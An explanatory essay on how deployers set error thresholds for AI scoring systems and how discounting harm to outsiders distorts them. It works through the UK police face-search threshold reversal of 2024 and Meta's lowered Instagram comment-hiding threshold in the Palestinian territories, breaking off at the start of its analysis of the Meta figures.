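# Setting AI error thresholds when false alarms harm people outside the organisation that deploys the system

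## How an error threshold is set and who pays for it

Many AI systems produce a score, and whoever runs them decides what to do with it. A face-matching program rates how closely a passer-by resembles a wanted person. A comment filter rates how likely a post is to break a platform's rules. Someone then has to set a threshold, which is how high the score must be before anything happens. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system and chooses its settings, whether or not it built the system.

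Lowering the threshold catches more of what the deployer is looking for but also flags more people who have nothing to do with it, and raising it does the reverse. Unless the system is perfect, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error, so whoever sets it has to decide how many errors of one kind to accept to avoid one of the other. The standard method for deciding this is old and fairly simple, but it assumes that whoever sets the threshold cares about all the harm the errors cause. Often some of that harm falls on outsiders, such as non-users, foreign residents and bystanders, who have no part in setting the threshold.

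### Two errors and a rare condition

A false positive happens when the system or its operator acts as if an absent condition were present, as when police stop an innocent person because of a match. A false negative happens when the condition is present and nobody acts.

Whether an error is called a false positive or a false negative depends on the action that the system triggers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a paper on safety tests for AI models, treats danger as the condition being tested for and delay as the response, so a needless delay is a false positive and the release of an unsafe model is a false negative. If the same test is described as a way of clearing models for release, the names swap, although the harms are the same. In some settings, neither action is obviously the alarm. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) deals with donor kidneys,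 which either stay in the normal order of offers or leave it. In that paper, a false positive means keeping a kidney in the normal order when it should have left. A claim that a system has "few false positives" therefore means little unless one also knows what happens to people when the system returns a positive.

Two measures of error are easy to confuse. The false positive rate, as Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, define it, looks only at people without the condition and asks what share of them the system flags anyway. Precision looks only at the flagged cases and asks what share of them are correct. The first can be very low while the second is terrible. Take a system that flags 90% of the people who have the condition and 1% of those who do not, and run it on two populations:

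| | Rare condition | Common condition |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People with the condition | 100 | 20,000 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 18,000 |
| False positives | 999 | 800 |
| Precision | 8% | 96% |

The system is the same in every column. In the first, 99,900 people don't have the condition and only 100 do, so wrongly flagging 1% of the larger group produces far more wrong flags than correct ones, and eleven flags in twelve are wrong. A vendor could still truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 1%. For half the flags in that population to be correct, the rate would have to fall below 0.1%. Most of the things that people build flagging systems to find, such as wanted persons in a crowd, are rare in this sense.

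### The cost-minimising threshold

Let p be the probability that the condition is present in a given case, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Acting turns out to be a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding back turns out to be a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice, or at least no worse, when the first is no larger than the second:

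(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) credits the first derivation to medical papers by Pauker and Kassirer in 1975 and 1980, and notes that Elkan reached the same result for machine learning in 2001. The result is now common in applied work. For example, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) gives it in this form for teams that sort through warnings of possible cyberattacks.

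Only the relative size of the two costs matters. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* that doubling both leaves every decision unchanged. The two can therefore be conveniently expressed as a cost ratio, the harm of one false positive divided by the harm of one false negative. A cost ratio of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a ratio of 4 gives 0.8, and a ratio of one quarter gives 0.2.

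In *Fairness On The Ground*, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues at Facebook (2021) imagine a doctor deciding on chemotherapy for patients in four risk groups, with a 10%, 16%, 25% or 50% chance of cancer. The doctor judges a missed cancer to be four times as bad as needless chemotherapy, so the threshold for treatment is a 20% chance of cancer. In the 25% group, treating everyone means six needless courses of treatment, for a total harm of 6, while treating no one means two missed cancers, for a total harm of 8, so the doctor should treat. In the 16% group, the harm is 5 if everyone is treated and 4 if no one is, so the doctor should not treat.

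The formula does not include how common the condition is. In the Facebook team's example, the cancer affects 26% of the women and 22% of the men, and the right threshold is 20% for both. If the probabilities are accurate, p already accounts for rarity, so few people reach the threshold when a condition is rare. The problem in the first column of the table above is that most of the people flagged had a low probability to begin with.

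Correct decisions have costs and benefits too, and Corbett-Davies and Goel give a longer formula that includes them. It gives the same threshold as the shorter one as long as each error cost measures the difference between the wrong decision and the right one. In their example of detention before trial, detaining someone costs the same whether or not that person would have gone on to commit a crime. If preventing the crime is worth twice the cost of detention, a missed case loses the difference between the two, which equals the cost of one detention. A false alarm also costs one detention, so the error costs are equal and the threshold is 50%.

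### Reading the cost ratio back from a threshold

Few deployers write down a cost ratio. They take a supplier's default, or copy a neighbour, or adjust the setting until the complaints die down. But anyone who knows the threshold t can run the rule in reverse and ask which cost ratio would have made it the best choice. The answer is the implied cost ratio:

t / (1 − t).

A threshold of 0.8 implies that a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, while a threshold of 0.1 implies that it is one ninth as bad.

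The same spam classifier can need different thresholds depending on what the filter does with the messages it blocks. An early filter from 1998 blocked a message only if the probability of spam exceeded 0.999. In *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* (2000), Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues observed that this treats losing one legitimate message as equal to letting 999 spam messages through. They thought that ratio reasonable if the filter deletes what it blocks. If it instead returns the message with an apology and asks the sender to repost it to a private address, they proposed a ratio of 9 and a threshold of 0.9. If it only marks the message and leaves it in the inbox, they proposed a ratio of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. Their ratio of 9 took into account the sender's extra work in reposting, although the sender has no say in how the recipient sets the filter.

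An implied cost ratio describes how someone acted, but doesn't prove that they believed one error was that much worse than the other. Bakalar and colleagues give the example of a doctor who treats women from the 25% risk group upwards but men from the 16% group upwards. These thresholds imply that a missed cancer is three times as bad as needless chemotherapy for a woman and about five times as bad for a man. The doctor may believe this, or may just be overestimating men's risk.

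The reverse calculation also relies on assumptions that often don't hold for real systems. The main one is that scores are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the cases with a score of 0.8 actually have the condition. Many systems' scores are not calibrated, and some do not even fall between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.8 may not mean a probability of 80%. The same score can also mean different things for different people. Corbett-Davies and Goel looked at COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, in one Florida county. Among defendants with a score of seven, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A system calibrated on one population may be miscalibrated for another, and outsiders are likely to belong to that other population.

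The remedy is to measure how often flags near the threshold were right. On a social network, harmless posts vastly outnumber harmful ones, so a simple average over a band of scores around the threshold gives more weight to the low end and underestimates how often flags at the threshold are right. The Facebook team corrects for this by fitting a weighted line through the band.

When precision is the only public figure, we can calculate only an upper limit on the threshold. Precision is an average over everyone flagged, including clear-cut cases far above the threshold, so with calibrated scores it cannot be lower than the threshold. If precision is 8%, the threshold is at most 8%, which means the deployer behaves as if a missed case were at least eleven times as bad as a false alarm.

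Dominitz and Manski show that when the prediction model is wrong, the textbook threshold may no longer be the best one, and choosing the model and threshold together can do better. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 versions of one kind of model on resampled COMPAS data. For nearly a quarter of the people in the test set, the versions split almost evenly on whether the person would reoffend. It is hard to read much moral meaning into a threshold when the estimated probability is that unstable.

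Practical limits such as staffing can set the threshold before the harms of each error are weighed. A unit with the staff to follow up fifty matches a day will take the top fifty, so its threshold is the score of the fiftieth match and depends on its staffing rather than its view of the harms. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, separate such fixed quotas from decisions that a deployer can take one at a time. The cost rule properly belongs to the second kind. They also show that judging a system by accuracy (the share of all decisions that are right) amounts to assuming that both errors are equally harmful. With a language model's help, they reviewed 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, used in more than half the papers. A good deal of work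 therefore rests on an assumption that the researchers may never have considered.

### When the errors fall on different people

In the cancer example, both errors, needless chemotherapy and untreated disease, harm the same patient. The doctor can therefore ask what is best for that person, and a patient who cares more about avoiding one error than the other can say so. Bakalar and colleagues contrast this with spam on social media, where a false positive mostly hurts the publisher whose post disappears, and a false negative hurts the reader who has to scroll past spam. Readers would want a much stricter filter than publishers, who would want one that blocks almost nothing. If the platform decides that a wrongly blocked post is ten times as bad as a piece of spam that gets through, the threshold is 0.91, but no fact about any one person's welfare determines that ratio. The Facebook team acknowledges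 this. It wants the ratio to reflect the platform's goals and values, and asks the platform to choose it openly. That is sensible, but it leaves the decision to a party that neither error harms directly.

Economists call a cost of a decision an externality when it falls on someone other than the decision-maker and the decision-maker does not pay for it. Helbling (2017) explains in *Externalities*, published by the International Monetary Fund, that private costs then differ from the costs to society, and choices that make sense privately may be inefficient for society as a whole. The same applies to thresholds, and Corbett-Davies and Goel remark that the best lending threshold for a bank need not be the best one for society.

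The formula needs only a small change to show the effect. Suppose the deployer counts a fraction a of the cost of false positives and a fraction b of the cost of false negatives. Its threshold becomes

aC_FP / (aC_FP + bC_FN).

Suppose a false positive does 4 units of harm and a false negative does 1. A deployer that counts all the harm should act when the probability that a case is positive is at least 0.8. If it counts only a quarter of the harm from false positives and all the harm from false negatives, it weighs the two errors equally and acts at 0.5 and above. At a probability of 0.6, acting has an expected harm of 0.4 × 4, or 1.6, while holding back has an expected harm of 0.6. The deployer counts only 0.4 of the harm from acting, so it acts. In every case between 0.5 and 0.8, acting reduces the expected harm that the deployer counts but increases the total.

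| Share of false-positive cost counted (a) | Share of false-negative cost counted (b) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The fifth row shows the opposite distortion. When missed cases, rather than false alarms, harm people outside the organisation, the deployer acts too seldom.

The outsider weight is the fraction of an outsider's loss that the deployer counts, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (counted in full). If outsiders bear all the harm from false positives, a equals this weight. If they bear only part of it, a is higher. A deployer that gives outsiders no weight but bears a quarter of the harm itself has a = 0.25, the same as one that gives outsiders a weight of 0.25 when they bear all the harm. Whether any weight below 1 is defensible is a moral question.

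The cost ratio implied by the new threshold is (a/b) × (C_FP / C_FN), so the threshold alone is not enough to show whether a deployer has discounted one of the harms. A threshold of 0.5 is consistent with a deployer that thinks the two harms are equal, but also with one that knows one harm is four times the other and discounts it to a quarter. To show that a deployer has discounted harm to outsiders, one needs either an independent estimate of the harms or a pair of thresholds that the same deployer applied to similar harms among different people.

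*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) models a lender and its applicants with separate tables of costs. The lender's break-even point depends only on its own table, and the applicants' burdens count only through an explicit weight on fairness between groups. A loan can improve an applicant's finances, and the applicant may come back. The paper's main result is that, under certain conditions, both the lender and the applicants therefore do better if the lender gives fairness a larger weight instead of a small one. It reports such cases in American credit-score data. The lender benefits because it meets the same population again, so a deployer that never deals again with the people it wrongly flags doesn't have this reason to find out that it was too harsh.

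### The right threshold with too little accuracy and too much use

The fractions a and b affect the threshold only through their ratio. If both kinds of error harm outsiders and the deployer discounts both harms equally, the fractions cancel and the threshold is where it should be, as in the last row of the table. An organisation whose system affects only outsiders might therefore choose the same threshold as one that counted those harms in full.

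The deployer would still have too little reason to improve the system. It pays the full cost of better training data, reviewers who know the local language and longer testing, while most of the benefit goes to people whose losses it discounts. Suppose an improvement costs 60,000 and would prevent errors that do 100,000 of harm. A deployer that counts only a quarter of that harm values the improvement at 25,000 and declines it. Checking the threshold or the calibration will not catch this. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone. Its scores can be perfectly calibrated within each neighbourhood, but it will still turn down creditworthy people who live in risky areas, because it ignores the income and credit history that would distinguish them from other applicants there.

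The same discount leads the deployer to use the system too much. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, separates how much care people take from how much of an activity they do. For drivers, this is the difference between how slowly they drive and how many miles they cover. In Shavell's model, the right amount of care minimises the cost of care plus expected harm, and the activity should expand only until the benefit of one more unit equals that sum. Someone who does not bear the harm goes past that point even when taking the right amount of care, because they count the cost of driving carefully for another mile but not the accidents that careful drivers still have.

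The two effects compound, as an invented example shows. Suppose a deployer spends x per use on accuracy, and the expected harm per use is 100 / (1 + x). If the deployer counts all the harm, its best choice is to spend 9, which leaves a harm of 10 and a total cost of 19. A deployer that counts only a quarter of the harm spends 4. The harm doubles to 20, but the deployer counts only 5 of it, so each use seems to cost 9 when it really costs 24. The deployer will then run the system wherever one more use brings in more than 9, including many uses that would not have been worthwhile even at a cost of 19.

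Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, reaches a similar result for firms that expose themselves to cyberattack by adopting AI systems. The firm chooses how widely to deploy and how much to spend on protection, and part of the damage from a breach spreads to customers, partners and infrastructure. In the illustrative figures for financial services, where the damage to others equals the damage to the firm, the firm deploys at a level of 1.84 on the model's scale. By Choi's formula, a planner who counted all the damage and could also set the firm's protection would deploy at about 0.53 and spend roughly twice as much on protection for each unit deployed. A regulator that could cap deployment but not set protection would do best, in Choi's example, with an even lower level of 0.26. The scale is arbitrary, so these figures are not estimates of what banks do. The firmer result is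 that, in the model, outside losses never justify more deployment than the firm would choose for itself. Liability and taxes are the usual ways to make the deployer bear those losses.

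## British police face searches: a stricter threshold adopted and withdrawn

In the autumn of 2024, Britain's police chiefs raised the threshold on a national face-matching system after learning that it wrongly picked out women, Black people and younger people more often than others. They lowered it again the following month. Few deployers leave a written record of why they changed a threshold, and fewer still count the effects. This case has both a written record and a count, although the count lacks the most important figure.

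### How a search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million police photographs of people in custody. All 43 forces in England and Wales can search it, as can the police in Scotland and Northern Ireland and the National Crime Agency. Together they run around 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. The Home Office, the interior ministry, bought the software.

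A search starts with a picture of somebody the police want to identify, usually from a security camera, a phone or a doorbell. The software, made by Cognitec, turns the face into a set of numbers and scores its similarity to the stored photographs. It returns the highest-scoring photographs that meet the threshold, up to a maximum number. Each is a candidate match, which means only that the software rates the two faces as alike. If the person in the picture has never been in custody, every candidate is the wrong person.

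A trained operator then compares the candidates with the picture by eye and sends any that seem to match to the investigating officer, who checks again and is supposed to look for other evidence before acting. The Home Office treats a match as intelligence, not evidence, and stresses that the algorithm makes no decisions.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) points out that a false match puts the people whose photographs are in the database at risk, because one of them may become a suspect. It does no harm to the unknown person in the picture. The people in the database are outside the police, although they live in the country whose police set the threshold. Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, for the newsroom Liberty Investigates and the newspaper *i*, that many of them have never been charged.

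### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the version of the software that the database uses. The laboratory recruited 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. It searched for their faces among about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. The volunteer's own photograph was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for another 3,914, where the correct result was an empty list.

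The second group of searches gives the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return at least one candidate above the threshold. Because it counts searches rather than people or candidates, it differs from both precision and the ordinary false positive rate. A rate of 1% means that 10 out of every 1,000 such searches return one or more candidates, all of them wrong matches.

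At a threshold of 0.8, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false candidate 0.04% of the time for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. By age, it was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

These numbers depend heavily on the threshold. In the table, the second column covers searches for people in the database, and the other three cover searches for people who are not in it.

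| Threshold | Correct person returned, per 1,000 | False candidate returned, per 1,000 | Same, Black women | Same, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 | 99 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 | 385 | 32 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 | 716 | 149 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 loses 8 correct matches per 1,000 and removes 299 false results. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 loses 55 correct matches and removes 2 false results. For these pictures, a threshold around 0.80 or 0.85 looks sensible under a wide range of views about how bad each error is, and thresholds at either end of the table look hard to defend.

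A stricter threshold makes false matches rarer for everyone, but the laboratory found that it also widens the relative gap between groups. Whether raising the threshold "reduces bias" therefore depends on whether bias is measured by the number of people falsely matched or by the ratio between groups. The number probably matters more to someone who might become a suspect by mistake.

The exact ratios are also uncertain. The standard error of the white figure is as large as the figure itself, as happens when a single volunteer accounts for every false match in the group. The rate for Black women could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. The measured gap between Black and white women is roughly a hundredfold, but the true gap might be much smaller or larger. A large gap clearly exists, though, because a difference of this size between white subjects and the others would arise by chance less than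 once in a thousand tests.

The laboratory also estimated which groups would come up as the top false candidate if police searched for the same mix of people as they arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of these candidates, although they account for 1% of arrests. Asian men would make up 27%, against 7% of arrests, and white men 29%, against 69%. These estimates come from a test database with equal numbers in each group, and a real database with more white men would return more white men as false candidates.

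The test was easier than police work in two ways. The national database holds about a hundred times as many photographs, so many more lookalikes can score above any given threshold. The volunteers' pictures were also mostly sharp and well posed, while security footage often is not. A blurred picture of the right person tends to score lower, so a strict threshold may lose more correct matches in practice than it did in the test.

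### Raised, then lowered

The published report dates from October 2025, but police chiefs knew its main finding by September 2024. They had learned from the laboratory's review that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the problem. This account comes from internal documents described by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian.

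The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed the order the month after giving it. In its documents, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex, and recorded the forces' view that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

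The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias about fourteen months after the chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said that her office had found out only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. In the meantime, the forces that wanted more matches could argue for them, while the regulator whose job includes protecting the people in the database did not know about the bias.

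The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office does say that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database. In the laboratory's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. But the figure is nearly useless for estimating false matches, because every threshold from 0.8 down to 0.7 gives a hit rate of 99% or more, while the false positive identification rate rises from 2.7% to 32.6%.

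A later figure suggests that the system has not become stricter since. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, says police inspectors counted 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. If that percentage measures the same thing as the 56% from 2024, the police now get candidates from a larger share of searches than before the brief change.

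### Why the figures cannot settle the argument

The higher threshold cut the number of searches returning a potential match from 560 to 140 in every 1,000. At 25,000 searches a month, that is about 10,500 fewer searches with a potential match to follow up. The published figures do not include how many of those lost results contained the right person, and the argument over the threshold depends on that number. A force notices immediately when it gets fewer candidates, whether or not the missing ones were right.

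The table below works through some possibilities, treating each lost result as either correct or false. The last column applies the comparison of harms behind the threshold formula. It shows how harmful a missed lead must be, as a multiple of the harm from a false result, for the lower threshold to be the better choice.

| Share of the 420 lost results that were correct | Correct leads lost | False results avoided | How many times as bad a missed lead must be |
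|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 | 399 | 19 |
| 25% | 105 | 315 | 3 |
| 50% | 210 | 210 | 1 |
| 75% | 315 | 105 | 0.33 |

On the figures in the bottom row, the chiefs were clearly right to reverse the order unless a false result is much worse than a missed lead. On those in the top row, they needed to believe that missing one correct lead is as bad as nineteen false results. That belief is not absurd if the lead concerns a rapist and a false result takes up two minutes of an operator's time, but it is much harder to accept if false results often lead police to visit the wrong person.

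The evidence on which row is closest is mixed. In the laboratory, even a threshold of 0.9 kept 92% of the correct matches, which suggests that most of what the forces lost was false. But real pictures are worse than the laboratory's, which would raise the share of lost results that were correct. The nearest thing to a count of real leads is in the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*, which found 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches by Police Scotland, or about 2%. Of those matches, 57 came from the Police National Database and the rest from a database of child abuse images. If 2% also held for the searches behind the 56% figure, at most 20 of the 420 lost results could have been correct, as in the top row. But the Scottish count is small and mixes two databases, and forces in England and Wales may search different kinds of pictures or record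 their successes differently.

The Home Office or the police could settle most of this with little effort by rerunning a sample of old searches at both thresholds. They could then count how many correct matches disappear at the stricter threshold, using only cases in which investigators later established who the person was.

### The police case and the reply to it

The police argue, in effect, that a false candidate does very little harm, because a trained operator will reject it or, if the operator gets it wrong, the investigating officer may notice. But a missed match may leave a violent offender free. Home Office tests in 2022, which Wilding and Boffey cite, found that a software upgrade the year before had increased the number of correct matches sevenfold. According to the chiefs' council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

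This argument may well be correct if the checks work as described. But it relies on the share of false candidates that get past both checks, which the laboratory did not measure because operators were outside the scope of its test. Whether the lower threshold is reasonable or reckless could depend on that share. On the figures in the table's top row, a share of 1% would mean that the lower threshold put four more people per 1,000 searches under investigation by mistake, or about a hundred a month across the country. At 0.01%, it would be one person a month.

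The clean record on wrongful arrests is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only what forces reported and leaves out people whom officers questioned but did not arrest. Wilding and Boffey say nobody knows how many such people there are. The clean record also did not last. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, notes that this kind of search was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

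Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of face recognition, questioned whether the system is useful only to those willing to accept its racial and gender biases. "Convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights", he told Wilding and Boffey. He added that wrong matches also waste police time. The forces asked for the lower threshold anyway, so either the extra candidates included enough correct ones to be worth the work, or rejecting the false ones takes very little effort. The first explanation supports the police, but the second should worry anyone relying on the checks, because they may be cursory.

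### What inspectors and auditors found in 2026

In response to the laboratory's report, the Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects the police in England and Wales, to look at how forces use the searches. The inspectors published their findings in November 2026, with conclusions about the human checks as well as the software.

Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence and needs further enquiries before anyone acts on it. Some did too little to corroborate a match, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on the result that they took what the inspectors called "inappropriate investigative action". The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to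 flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly, and that users were uploading blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. Forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so some people were at risk of a false match only because their photographs were still on file.

This evidence does not show what share of false candidates staff miss, and "a small number of cases" may be very small compared with nearly 300,000 searches a year. But it rules out the strongest version of the police argument, that trained staff reliably catch the software's mistakes. CaraComp adds that forces do not always log their searches. If so, many mistakes would leave no record, and the absence of reported wrongful arrests would be even weaker evidence.

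In August 2026 the ICO reported on its audits of five police forces. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, notes that compliance was worse for retrospective searches than for live matching, in which cameras scan passers-by. The ICO asked for clearer senior oversight, better training and record keeping, and checks that the systems are accurate and that forces are reducing the risk of bias. But the ICO's audits were unlikely to resolve the threshold question. Police Professional's *ICO steps up scrutiny of police use of FRT*, on the audit of South Wales Police and Gwent Police, quotes the regulator as saying that it concentrates on governance and the use of personal information "rather than a detailed assessment of the technology".

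### A new law and a replacement algorithm

No British statute deals specifically with police face recognition. Forces rely on common law, data protection and equality law, and various codes and policies. The government consulted on a replacement between December 2025 and February 2026, and announced its plans on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) commits the government to a statutory framework for face recognition and similar technologies, with specific powers and duties for users and a single independent oversight body to take over the work of the existing ones.

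Under the plans in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police technologies would have to undergo independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and the government would write a code of practice for all forces. In extreme cases, the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a system. If these arrangements had existed in 2024, someone outside the police would at least have had standing to object to the reversal.

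It is unclear whether such a body would decide on thresholds. William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asks who will judge whether a given use is effective and acceptable, how national technical standards will emerge and whether the new body will have enough resources. He expects the details in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November.

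The government's other answer is a new algorithm from Idemia. In December 2025, the Home Office planned to trial it in police work early the next year. By November 2026, it said that forces could begin to roll it out "from next year", so the replacement is not yet in general use. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the database had been running Cognitec software from 2020, although the company has updated its software several times since.

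The Home Office now describes the new algorithm as "without bias". Its second *Summary* (2025), on the Idemia tests, claims only that the algorithm has settings at which it is highly accurate and shows no significant variation between groups. The old software also has settings with no significant variation in false matches. At 0.85, the laboratory found the differences too small to be statistically significant, and at 0.9 it found no false matches. But at 0.9 the software missed more Black subjects, finding 87% of them compared with 98% of Asian subjects. The new algorithm is probably better, because it may offer such a setting while losing fewer correct matches. Somebody still has to choose that setting and keep it when forces ask for more leads. The Home Office says that policing can consider changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy", which is how the 2024 reversal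 happened.

### Live matching on the street and at the border

Live facial recognition systems compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people and alert officers nearby. The Home Office's Immigration Enforcement command is expanding its use of them at ports to find people who have breached deportation orders or are wanted for immigration offences. McConvey (2026) reported in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* that the command set rules for this use in October 2026, including accuracy thresholds. Official figures for the port of Holyhead, in *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, record a threshold of 0.64 in 2025, while some police forces use 0.6.

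The laboratory warns that scores from different algorithms are not directly comparable, so these thresholds are not necessarily laxer than 0.8. A more informative measure is how far each threshold is from the point at which that system's errors begin to fall unevenly across groups. In an earlier test of the NeoFace software for live use, the laboratory found that false matches increased at 0.58 and 0.56 and affected Black people significantly more often, as Computer Weekly reported. A police threshold of 0.6 on that software is just above those settings, and 0.64 would leave a wider margin if the port cameras run the same software. The database searches appear to use a threshold at which errors are already uneven, since the differences are clear at 0.8 and the operational setting seems to be 0.8 or lower.

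One plausible reason for the difference is that people outside the force notice false alerts in the street. An officer stops a stranger, who can usually prove who they are, and the force has to record the error. POST reports that 2,067 of the London force's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct and they led to 962 arrests. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for database searches, where an operator can dismiss a false candidate in private and the person in the photograph never hears about it.

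A precision of more than 99% still leaves some people wrongly stopped. Shaun Thompson, a London anti-knife-crime activist, told Wilding and Boffey that live cameras misidentified him and police held him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity. He was not arrested, and in December 2025 he was pursuing a legal case against the Metropolitan Police. He knew what had happened and whom to sue, unlike someone whose custody photograph comes up in a search.

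The people scanned at Holyhead are travellers, and some will be foreign residents with no vote in Britain. The first deployment in November 2025 scanned 2,038 faces from ten sailings and produced no alerts. At the London force's false alert rate of 0.0003%, police would expect to scan more than 300,000 faces before the first false alert, so 2,038 scans are far too few to show whether the port's threshold is right.

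## Meta's comment filter in the Palestinian territories after October 2023

In October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza, Meta set a much lower threshold for hiding Instagram comments as hostile. It lowered the threshold across part of the Middle East, then lowered it again for the Palestinian territories alone. The British police refuse to say which threshold they use, but press reports give Meta's as percentages, so we can work out what they imply about the two errors. However, a score of 25% may not have meant the same thing during the war as before it.

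### How the filter hides a comment

Instagram runs comments through a classifier, a program that estimates how likely each one is to break Meta's rule on "hostile speech", which includes harassment and incitement to violence. According to The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024), Meta normally hides a comment when that estimate reaches 80%.

Hiding a comment is milder than deleting it, but harder to notice. Users told 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, that Instagram had moved their comments to the bottom of the page, where readers had to click to see them. The Markup tested this by deliberately posting comments that broke the rules on spam and bullying. Most became invisible to everyone except their author or went into a section for hidden comments. Instagram sent no notice and offered no way to appeal.

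Some of Instagram's decisions to hide comments look like plain mistakes. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) describes the hidden comment in its title and another that consisted only of hashtags such as #Gaza and #ceasefirenow. A Meta spokesman replied that the company hid the flag only in "offensive" contexts that broke its rules, and pointed to a ban on mocking anyone's death. That ban could justify hiding flags under a post about a murdered Israeli, but it poorly explains why Instagram hid a comment of hearts and flags under a video of a pro-Palestinian demonstration in Jordan.

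### The reported cuts

The percentages come from an October 2023 Wall Street Journal report, which other outlets repeated. *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism* (Shtaya, 2023) explains most clearly what they covered. For comments on Instagram posts, Meta first cut the certainty its filter required from 80% to 40% in Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, then to 25% in the Palestinian territories only.

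Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports the same sequence of events and adds Meta's reasons. The first threshold cut had worked well enough in the other four countries, but violent content kept coming from the Palestinian areas. A Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more Palestinian comments were breaking the rules, so the company had to lower the threshold further to get the same results there as elsewhere.

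The Markup mentions only the 40% figure, and The Intercept only the 25%. The Polis Project's *Algorithmic Politics*, a January 2026 essay by two 7amleh researchers, applies both figures to Arabic content in Palestine generally and describes Meta as taking it down. The narrower version is probably right, since both Shtaya and Ynetnews tie the change to a surge in comments. But these accounts seem to go back to a single newspaper story, so their agreement on the numbers is not independent confirmation.

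Meta separately told the Oversight Board, a body it created to review its moderation decisions, that it had lowered the thresholds for its graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying classifiers. The changes applied to content from Israel and Gaza in every language, and the Board gave no percentages. A year later, a source leaked internal documents about the Instagram change to the BBC. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* reports that an engineer had warned that the change might introduce "a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Meta confirmed the measure and said that a "spike in hateful content" from the Palestinian territories had made it necessary.

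### What the percentages imply

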